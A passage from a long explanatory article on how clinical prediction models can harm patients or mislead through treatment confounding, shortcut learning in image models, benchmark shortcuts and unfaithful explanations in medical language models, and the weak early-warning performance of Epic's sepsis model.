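- It is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after use is at least as high as it was before.

The asthma model is harmful but not self-fulfilling, while the intensive care model is harmful and self-fulfilling. This formal meaning of "self-fulfilling" is narrower than the ordinary one in some ways and wider in others. It depends only on the change in AUC, so a model can qualify even if its AUC is poor or it helps patients.

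The theory also needs three assumptions. Under the old policy, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Under the new policy, they treat one group and not the other. The proportion of patients in each group stays the same. Given these, it is possible to work out whether the model did harm from the old policy, the kind of rule and the direction in which the AUC moved:

| Whom the new rule treats | Whom doctors treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
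|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | no one | beneficial | harmful |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | everyone | beneficial | harmful |
| Patients with a high predicted risk | no one | harmful | beneficial |

The table works because only one group's care changes. In the intensive care example, doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only patients with a good outlook (group B), so group B's outcomes don't change. A higher AUC means the gap between the groups has widened, which can only have happened because group A did worse. In the asthma example, doctors used to admit everyone and now admit only high-risk patients. The AUC fell because the patients with lower predicted risk, who are no longer admitted, did worse.

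The table does not include a model's AUC on past patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results without using it, which is why they warn about external validation.

They also prove that if the treatment helps both groups, the AUC will rise when doctors reserve it for patients with a good outlook and fall when they instead give it to patients at high risk. The AUC is therefore informative about harm only if the treatment might hurt one of the groups. If it helps everyone, withdrawing it from a group is harmful and extending it to a group is beneficial, whichever way the AUC moves.

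The researchers tested whether harmful self-fulfilling models require unusual conditions by repeating the calculation over a grid of values. They varied the treatment's odds ratio, which measures its effect on the odds of the outcome, from 1/2.5 to 2.5, and made one of the groups 20% or 50% of the patients. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared at moderate treatment effects, and even where the treatment worked equally well in both groups. For some of these values, a harmful policy raised the AUC by more than 0.1. The problem therefore doesn't depend on extreme assumptions, but the populations were invented, so these calculations can't show how often it happens in hospitals.

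The assumption about the old policy is probably the hardest to meet, since doctors rarely treat everyone or no one. The asthma example fits only if "treatment" means admission to hospital and whatever care follows. If it means intensive care, the old policy already differed between patients with and without asthma, and the table does not apply. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave predictors with more than two values, and old policies that varied between patients, to future work. They recommend the table only for checking whether a model did harm after a hospital has used it without a proper evaluation.

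### Calibration before and after use

Calibration behaves differently from the AUC, and van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a separate theorem about it. Suppose a model is well calibrated on past patients, and doctors then use it to treat one group and not the other. The model stays well calibrated only if, for each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment has no effect on the outcome.

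A calibrated model's prediction for a group equals that group's past death rate. If the model is still calibrated after doctors start using it, the group's new death rate also equals that prediction, so the rate has not changed. If doctors changed the group's treatment and its death rate stayed the same, the treatment makes no difference to deaths in that group.

In the intensive care example, the model predicts that 40% of group A will die, but 70% do. This loss of calibration shows harm that the AUC missed. A helpful model also loses calibration, but in the other direction, because the patients it identifies as high-risk are treated and die less often than predicted. A hospital that assumed every loss of calibration was a fault might therefore withdraw a model that was saving lives.

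Van Amsterdam and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they conclude that a model calibrated both before and after use is not useful for treatment decisions. The theorem concerns only the outcome the model predicts, and a treatment that doesn't affect that outcome may still be expensive or unpleasant. If the pneumonia project had found patients who did just as well at home, sending them home would have been worthwhile, even though deaths would not have changed and the model would have stayed calibrated.

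The proof also relies on there being only two groups, with different predictions. In a model with many predictors, patients with quite different features can share the same predicted risk, so a new policy could help some of them and harm others while their overall death rate stayed the same. In a realistic model, continued good calibration is therefore weaker evidence that nothing has changed than it is in the theorem.

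### Models that lose accuracy because they work

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) described the benign version of this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. They argued that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 patients go untreated, and 20% of one group and 10% of the other die. A model that predicts these risks correctly has an AUC of 0.60. A hospital then starts treating everyone with a predicted risk above 15%. If treatment cuts deaths in the high-risk group to 12%, the AUC falls to 0.53, and if it cuts them to 5%, the AUC falls to 0.41. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model like this, whose use helps patients but lowers its AUC, "beneficial self-defeating".

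When a model's accuracy drops, the usual response is to retrain it on recent data. Lenert and colleagues warned that this may not be the best response, and the example shows why. In the recent records, the death rate is 5% in the formerly high-risk group and 10% in the other group. A model retrained on these records puts nobody above the 15% threshold, so the hospital stops the treatment and deaths in the high-risk group rise from 50 back to 200. This repeats the asthma error, except that here the hospital's own use of a model produced the misleading records.

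Retraining can also make a pessimistic model more pessimistic. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical patient with severe lung failure after a transplant of blood-forming stem cells. A model gives the patient a 9% chance of survival. The hospital's cut-off for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, is 10%, so the patient does not get it and dies. When developers retrain the model, they include this death and others like it, and recorded survival among such patients falls further. The model is then even less likely to place the next such patient above the cut-off.

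Vaid, Sawant and colleagues tested these effects in a 2023 simulation study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. According to a summary by Belli (2023), *Study evaluates the effectiveness of predictive AI in healthcare settings, identifies shortcomings*, they used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two institutions, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They simulated three situations:

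- A hospital retrains a model after using it.
- A hospital develops a new model after another model has already been in use.
- A hospital uses two models at the same time.

The researchers found that using a model could change the conditions it was trained under and make it perform worse. One model's use could also affect another's performance. If one model warns of kidney damage and doctors respond with treatment that also prevents deaths, a separate model that predicts death will have learned from patients who did not receive that treatment. In *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, one of the researchers describes a "model-eat-model world" in which a carelessly deployed model can eventually make itself useless.

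The admissions were real, but the models' effect on care was simulated, so the size of any loss depends on how often the simulated doctors act on a prediction and how much their action helps. A hospital where staff ignore the model would see little of this loss.

### Choosing which risk to predict

One proposed remedy is to predict the untreated risk from the start, or more generally the risk under a stated treatment. Researchers call this prediction under intervention, or counterfactual prediction. Dickerman and Hernán suggest recognising it by the "what if" in the question. For example, the five-year risk of death if nobody could have a heart transplant is a counterfactual prediction, while the five-year risk for people who receive the same care as those in the records is an ordinary one. In seminar slides, van Geloven rewrites the pneumonia question as the 30-day risk of death if a patient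 with given features is admitted to hospital. To decide between hospital and home, a doctor would compare that with the risk if the same patient is not admitted.

Dickerman and Hernán argue that such a model may also stay accurate for longer. In the example of the two untreated groups, the high-risk group's risk without treatment remains 20% however many of its members the hospital treats, so the estimate doesn't need revising when deaths fall to 5%. Dickerman, Dahabreh and colleagues have since applied the approach to HIV in *Predicting counterfactual risks under hypothetical treatment strategies* (2022), aiming to predict risk in populations that differ in how doctors treat them.

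The drawback of counterfactual prediction is that nobody can fully check it against the records. The developers of an ordinary model can set some patients aside and count how many die. But the records of patients who received a treatment don't show what would have happened without it. The developers have to assume that they have measured everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome. Dickerman and Hernán stress that developers cannot confirm this assumption from the data, and they consider counterfactual prediction riskier than ordinary prediction for that reason.

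The difficulty is worse in the asthma example, because no patient with asthma stayed at home. One requirement that van Geloven and colleagues list is that the data include some untreated patients of every kind the model will make predictions for, or enough similar patients to make up for their absence. Without them, a counterfactual model has no more information than the original model did about how patients with asthma would do at home.

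In their commentary *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) respond to an article claiming that any non-causal prediction model "may be futile at best" and harmful at worst, which they call overstated and misleading. They argue that a risk model is meant to predict a person's probability of an outcome from a set of features, whether or not those features cause it, not to show what would happen if someone changed one of them.

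That defence is fair for many uses. A patient starting dialysis may reasonably want to know the 43% figure, since the patient may get a transplant. Dickerman and Hernán accept that ordinary prediction is adequate where treatment patterns stay effectively constant, or where the treatment is weak or reaches few patients. But the defence doesn't cover a hospital that uses a prediction to decide who receives the treatment that shaped it. Van Geloven and colleagues make this distinction separately for each treatment. A model of heart disease can treat diet and most drugs as part of usual care, but if doctors will use it to decide who gets statins, its developers have to account for statins separately.

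## Audits of trained models in records, images and text

Developers have to know that a treatment has affected their model's predictions before they can account for that treatment separately. Researchers look for such effects by auditing trained models. In an interpretable model, they search the curves for shapes that disease alone is unlikely to produce. With a black-box model, they compare accuracy across patient groups, or change part of the input and see whether the output changes.

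### Predicted risks that fall as patients get sicker

Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, returned to the pneumonia records from 78 hospitals and again fitted a sum of plotted terms. They measured the suspicious effects after adjusting for the other variables. A history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10.9%, the average in these records, a 20% reduction in the odds lowers the risk to 8.9%. The researchers report that the effects do not depend on the type of model or training method, which makes it more likely that the neural network of the 1990s had learned them too.

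Some measurements had equally strange risk curves. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a level above 5 mg/dL usually means they are failing. Yet predicted risk was lower for patients above that level. For blood urea nitrogen, another waste product, risk rose quickly between 30 and 40 mg/dL and then stayed level up to 80. Predicted risk also jumped when systolic blood pressure fell below 80 mmHg.

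Lengerich and colleagues argue that, without treatment, risk would probably rise smoothly with such measurements. They suspect that the jumps and reversals appear because doctors start treatment, or treat more aggressively, once a measurement passes a round number. Hospital scoring systems encourage this. APACHE II and SOFA, both used in intensive care, have a cut-off at a creatinine level of 3.5 mg/dL.

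The researchers simulated eight situations to check that treatment thresholds could produce these shapes. They combined four assumptions about what a treatment does (it flattens the risk curve, limits the risk, lowers the measurement or helps everyone equally) with two about whether doctors follow the threshold strictly or loosely. The curve could jump suddenly when doctors followed the threshold strictly, and these jumps became humps when they followed it loosely.

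The table below shows both effects with invented numbers. Untreated risk rises by 2 percentage points for each unit of some measurement, and treatment holds the risk at 10%, so treatment is worthwhile above level 5. The strict doctors wait until level 8 to treat, while the loose ones treat 10% of patients at level 6, 30% at level 7, 70% at level 8 and everyone at level 9.

| Level | Untreated risk | Risk with treatment | Recorded deaths, strict threshold | Recorded deaths, loose threshold |
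|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | 12% | 10% | 12% | 11.8% |
| 7 | 14% | 10% | 14% | 12.8% |
| 8 | 16% | 10% | 10% | 11.8% |
| 9 | 18% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model trained on either set of records would rate a patient at level 9 as safer than one at level 7. Patients at levels 6 and 7 lose out, because treatment would have lowered their risk to 10%. If doctors moved the threshold to 5, the curve would rise to 10% without a jump and stay there.

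Lengerich and colleagues therefore treat a jump or a fall as a possible sign that doctors start treatment too late. But if a treatment cuts the risk of death by the same amount at every level, and has harsh side effects or is in short supply, even a sensible threshold would leave a sudden drop in the curve.

### Two tests for suspicious shapes

The researchers also automated the search. Their model consists of small decision trees, so each curve is a series of steps, and they needed a way to tell which steps matter. For each step, they draw a second version of the curve with a straight line in place of the step, then compare how well the two versions fit the patients' outcomes:

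*T* = log P(outcomes | curve with the step) − log P(outcomes | curve with the straight line)

A large positive *T* means that the recorded deaths are much more probable if the jump is real.

The test for reversals records whether the curve rises or falls between neighbouring points and finds where its direction changes. It keeps only the peaks, because a valley usually marks a healthy range with danger on both sides. In the pneumonia data, the creatinine curve has a valley at about 1 mg/dL, a healthy level, and a suspicious peak at about 3.5 mg/dL. As in 2015, the researchers checked the curves on random resamples to help discard shapes caused by a handful of unusual cases.

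Neither test would have found the asthma problem. The graph for asthma has only two values, so it can't have a peak, and any yes-or-no variable produces the same single step between them. The tests would also miss a treatment that lowered risk gradually along the whole curve.

### Creatinine and sodium in intensive care

The pneumonia records used for the model do not show which treatments patients received, so Lengerich and colleagues turned to MIMIC, a collection of intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They fitted a model to each of its three versions, which contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays and together span about three decades. For the newest version, they also plotted how often patients received particular treatments at each level of a measurement.

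A healthy blood sodium level is between 135 and 145 mEq/L. In all three versions, the predicted risk of death rose on either side of that range, but above 150 it began to fall. A patient above 155 had a lower predicted risk than one at 145. Use of water and electrolyte treatments, such as sugar solution and dilute salt solution, increased at around 150, a common marker of moderately high sodium.

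For creatinine, the newest model gave the highest risk to patients with levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL, and the risk fell sharply at higher levels. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis for very ill patients, rose steeply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6 mg/dL. The drop in risk was stronger in the newest records than in the previous version, and the researchers think the treatment may have become more effective.

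Other oddities faded with time. The sharp rise in risk with blood urea nitrogen became smaller, as did the jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60, though a jump at 80 remained. The researchers attribute the smaller rise with blood urea nitrogen to better treatment and to scores that combine several measurements.

This is better evidence for treatment confounding than anything in the pneumonia study, because the records show that doctors gave more treatment to the patients whose predicted risk was unexpectedly low. But it is still only a match between two curves. The match is also imperfect for creatinine, because dialysis became much more common at 3 mg/dL, yet risk was highest between 3 and 5.

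Other explanations are possible. Someone who has been on dialysis for years can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill, while a moderately raised level may mean that a severe infection has just caused the kidneys to begin failing. The second patient could be in more danger even if both received the same care. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare patients who received dialysis with similar patients at the same creatinine level who did not. Lengerich and colleagues accept that only prospective studies, which follow patients from the start, can establish that the thresholds cause the deaths. They also warn that some jumps may reflect a shortage of patients at certain levels.

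The researchers also write that any accurate model trained on these records has learned that severe sodium excess is less dangerous than moderate excess, though they didn't audit the many models that other groups have built from MIMIC. Still, a model that missed such a strong pattern would predict the recorded deaths less well, so developers who select models for accuracy will tend to choose ones that have learned it.

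### The hour of a blood test

Hospital records also reflect what doctors were thinking before treatment began. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients who received care at two Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they examined whether the result or the timing better predicted three-year survival.

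Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high one at that time. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Patients who had a normal count less than a day after a previous test also had a lower survival rate, at 78.9%, than patients with abnormal counts who had gone at least a year between tests.

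For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having the test ordered was associated with the patient's chance of survival, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. Of these, 211 were associated with worse survival. The other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that healthy people have at routine check-ups, were associated with better survival. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of the 174 tests where the researchers could compare the two.

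Agniel and colleagues chose very simple models, with one laboratory test at a time, so these figures don't show how much a full risk model would rely on timing. Part of the effect may be biological, because some measurements vary over the day. But a developer who gives a model every time stamp in the record gives it evidence of the doctors' suspicions as well as the patients' results. Such a model may forecast deaths well but add little to what doctors already suspect, which is a particular concern for sepsis alerts. It could also fail at a hospital that draws everyone's blood at 4 am, because the timing there wouldn't reflect doctors' suspicions.

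The signal can mislead researchers too. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, scientists first attributed a 24-hour pattern in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock. Later work traced it at least partly to hospitals testing sicker patients more often.

Removing the time stamps may not be enough, since a missing result also shows that nobody ordered the test. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses 39 laboratory measurements after filling in the missing ones. Its developers acknowledge that the model can still partly detect the pattern of testing, and they ran control analyses to measure how much that pattern contributed. Developers of other models could do the same with little effort.

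### Recognising the hospital in an X-ray

Image models receive no separate data on when or where a test was done, but they can often infer it from the image. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new X-rays from those two institutions and on 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. The pneumonia labels came from radiologists' reports, and the rates were 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

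A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined figure was higher because it included pairs of patients from different institutions. If one patient in such a pair has pneumonia and the other doesn't, the first probably came from Mount Sinai, so a network that recognises the hospital can rank most of these pairs correctly without using any evidence from the lungs. Scoring every X-ray by its hospital's average pneumonia rate, and ignoring the image, was enough for an AUC of 0.861.

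A separate network could identify the source of 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to mark left and right. Cropping out the tokens would not have hidden the source, because most regions of the image contained enough information to identify the hospital.

A network can recognise a hospital, but the pneumonia network may not have used this ability. To find out, the researchers assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. The sets differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from, and the overall pneumonia rate was always 5%.

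| Pneumonia rate in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC on the same two institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network scored on cases from the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana, where identifying the hospital didn't help, every network trained on unbalanced data scored lower than the one trained on balanced data. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the gains at the training hospitals are too large to be due to chance. Since the researchers had changed only the distribution of cases, the results are strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut.

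Training on a single hospital doesn't remove the risk. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly identified whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The emergency department's images were also stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only after looking through them by hand.

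### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network that had learned to detect this condition and 13 others from a public set of 112,120 NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a drain.

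He then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain. About 80% of those with a collapsed lung did. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. These figures are not quite consistent, since the overall AUC should be about 0.91 if the comparison patients were the same throughout. The gap between the two groups is large either way.

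A chest drain has an obvious medical connection to a collapsed lung, unlike the ruler beside a cancerous mole, but it is a poor basis for a diagnosis because it appears only after a doctor has made one. Patients without drains most need the network's help, since an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal, while a treated one is usually much less dangerous. As in the asthma problem, past treatment affected the data, and the model did worst where that treatment was absent.

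The gap in AUC does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains, because doctors may leave small collapses to heal without a drain, and small collapses are harder to see. The same study found that a network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, a difference that can be explained without a shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence, from two sets of chest X-rays in which networks were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present. This held for both men and women and for images labelled as having no collapse. A firmer test would add or erase a drain and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

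Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such groups without a radiologist. They used a standard clustering program to group the images of collapsed lungs by the network's internal representation. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with more errors, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer errors. The method worked much less well on bone X-rays, where it barely separated the groups the researchers already knew were important. Someone also has to look at the clusters and recognise what the images have in common.

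### Skin markings and COVID-19

Surgeons often outline a suspicious mole in violet ink before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether this ink affected a melanoma-detecting neural network already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images with 130 lesions each. Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores and led it to flag significantly more harmless moles. This is probably because doctors mark the moles they already suspect, so ink and cancer would have appeared together in the training images. Approval had not prevented the problem, but doctors can avoid it by photographing the mole before they draw on the skin.

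Researchers rushed to build models for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some of the data they used made shortcuts almost inevitable. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray*, a study from Lombardy, points out that most published models used a collection of X-rays of children aged 1 to 5 in Guangzhou as their examples of patients without COVID-19. The patients with COVID-19 were not young children, so a network could score well by telling a small child's chest from an adult's. This flaw in the data doesn't show what any particular network had learned.

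A fall in accuracy on new patients also does not by itself show that a model relied on a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, found that a COVID-19 model with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays scored 0.67 on another set from the same institution. The second set covered almost an extra year of the pandemic. A shortcut could have caused the fall, but so could a change in the disease, the patients or the way the images had been divided for training. To find the cause, researchers have to vary one of these at a time, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates.

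### Answering questions without the picture

Newer systems accept text and images together and can answer questions on almost any medical topic. Developers often judge them by benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether high scores on these benchmarks depend on reading the images. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiple-choice questions that pair a short case description with a medical image, then altered the questions. The table shows GPT-5's results on two benchmarks, named after the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA*.

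| Change to the questions | Number of questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image (JAMA) | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Remove the image (NEJM) | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image (NEJM questions that need it) | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| With the image already removed, shuffle the options | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| With the image already removed, replace all four wrong options | 175 | 37.7% | 20.0% |
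| Swap the image for one that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The small fall on JAMA doesn't show that the model took a shortcut. Clinicians who reviewed the benchmark judged that its questions were mostly answerable from the text, so a good doctor could also have answered most of them without the images.

The 175 questions are more informative, because clinicians agreed that nobody could answer them without the image. Guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 each scored about 37% without the images. GPT-4o scored 3.4%, mostly because it declined to answer, which is arguably what a doctor would want.

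When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant answers from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the rate for guessing. If the model had memorised the right answers, it should still have picked them out, and more easily. Its extra points seem instead to have come from the original set of options, perhaps because people who write exam questions choose wrong answers that resemble the right one. With the image, the same replacement raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9%, so the model did use the picture to rule out answers that didn't fit.

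The other results are less clear. Without an image, GPT-5 gave 10 fewer correct answers out of 175 when the options were shuffled, and the researchers take this as a sign that it relied on their order. With the image, it gave 8 more correct answers after shuffling, which they suggest was probably due to chance or to less distraction from the wrong options. Both changes are small enough that they could well be due to chance.

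When Gu and colleagues swapped the image so that a different option became correct, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They describe this fall as a sign that the model had memorised links between pictures and answers. But GPT-5 must often have used the new picture, because a model that ignored it and kept its old answers would have missed almost every question it had previously answered correctly. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the replacement images may have been harder to interpret.

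All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and Gu and colleagues found that newer models did better than older ones even under the harder conditions. But a more recent study of chest X-rays, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), found that models' performance could drop sharply on particular findings even when their average accuracy looked good. The researchers repeated their main test on a set of images in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung, partly because the labels in the older NIH collection include collapsed lungs in images taken after treatment.

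### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 text-only questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, which left 68 usable questions. The researchers argued that the change should make no difference to a model that works out the answer from the case.

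All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 55 to 29. The other three models lost between 18 and 25 correct answers each, though the article's text and table differ on which model lost how many.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the falls in scores as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. But the altered questions are also harder, because a model has to be confident enough to reject every option instead of just finding the best one. Many exam questions ask for the *most likely* diagnosis or the *best* next step, and a test-taker who reasons well might still settle for a reasonable second choice. The study didn't put the altered questions to doctors, so nobody knows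 how far their scores would have fallen. The added difficulty doesn't explain the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B as easily, since both faced the same questions.

Memorised answers are less useful when the questions keep changing. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) developed a benchmark that researchers can regenerate and used it to compare six leading models in a round-robin format. They write that such models still do much better on multiple-choice exams than on complex medical reasoning.

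### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Unlike an X-ray network, a language model can give reasons for its answer in plain English. If those reasons were what produced the answer, a doctor could audit each decision by reading them.

Gu and colleagues give examples of why this is unsafe. They asked GPT-5 to explain correct answers it had given without seeing the image, and it described features of a picture that wasn't there. In other cases, a model misread an image and then built a detailed argument on the mistake. The researchers found these cases by reading explanations and don't report how common they were.

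They also asked models to reason step by step before answering around 100 questions from two benchmarks. Accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 percentage points. Writing out the steps therefore didn't reliably improve accuracy. The results don't show whether the models followed the steps they wrote.

*Medical reasoning in LLMs* compares a doctor's reasoning with that of DeepSeek R1, whose reasoning users can read. Such a comparison doesn't establish how the model reached its answer. A model could write an explanation that any specialist would accept and still have chosen its answer because of a familiar phrase in the question. A more direct test would change a detail that the model cites, such as a blood pressure reading, and check whether the answer changes when it should. Researchers could also alter a step in the written reasoning and see whether the model reaches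 a different conclusion.

Little work of this kind seems to exist for medicine. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025) surveyed research on medical language models and found a "surprising lack of studies" on how they reason, as opposed to how often they are right. Until someone runs such tests, a doctor can check whether a model's stated reasons are medically sound, but can't assume that they explain its answer.

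### From dependence to harm

Audits can show that a model relies on a feature. Whether that reliance harms anyone depends on how people use the output, and none of these studies followed patients whose care a model had influenced.

Zech and colleagues warn that the network that relied on chest drains might miss a collapsed lung in an emergency department, where patients arrive without drains. If the hospital used the network to decide which X-rays a radiologist should read first, a patient could die waiting. If a radiologist read every image promptly, the mistake might have no effect, unless the network's output made the radiologist less careful. Reliance on violet ink could be less harmful than it looks, because a surgeon who has outlined a mole has probably already decided to remove it.

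A model can pass an audit and still be unsafe. Researchers can test only for the features they think of, and Zech and colleagues found the reversed colours in their own data only by chance. A model can also depend entirely on sound medical evidence and still lead to harm, as in the invented example of rationed intensive care.

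## What happened when risk models were used in hospitals

Researchers have taken particular interest in sepsis alerts, one type of risk model that hospitals already use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients are more likely to survive if they receive antibiotics and fluids early. An alert therefore helps most if it reaches staff before they recognise the sepsis themselves.

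### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that makes software for patient records, released one of the most widely used sepsis models. The original version is a logistic regression that gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,500 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis, and just 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

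Even the model's correct flags added little. It identified 843 patients with sepsis, but about 660 of them received antibiotics in time anyway. An alert could have prompted earlier treatment for the other 183, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had defined it by billing codes alone, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. Later research, reported in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once.

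### Accuracy before staff began to act

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested whether the model could identify sepsis before doctors suspected it. They used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They gave each patient the highest score the model had produced up to a chosen time, then moved that time earlier.

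| Predictions counted | AUC | Patients with sepsis flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before staff ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The figure of 0.87 does not measure early warning, because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (which checks the blood for bacteria) or a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen). In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

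Clinical orders reflect what staff already suspect, as does a blood test at 4 am. Epic included antibiotics among the model's predictors, so a doctor who suspects sepsis and prescribes them can raise the patient's score and trigger a sepsis alert. The AUC fell to 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before a blood culture order, but only to 0.61 when they counted those made before an order for fluids.

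The earlier predictions were also based on less information. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record when staff first acted, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two causes, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall came from predicting earlier and the remaining 0.06 from having fewer orders. The split is approximate because the models differed in other ways.

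Epic's sepsis model was no better than guessing when a warning would have been most useful. Kamran and colleagues also cite a study that found no improvement in how quickly patients with sepsis received antibiotics when staff used the model. An Epic spokesperson replied that other organisations had published evidence that the model benefited patients under different working arrangements, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

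Reading the formula might not have exposed this problem, because the weights don't show when each piece of information becomes available. A positive weight on antibiotics would look reasonable, unlike the negative weight on asthma, since patients taking antibiotics are more likely to have a serious infection.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It consists of many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

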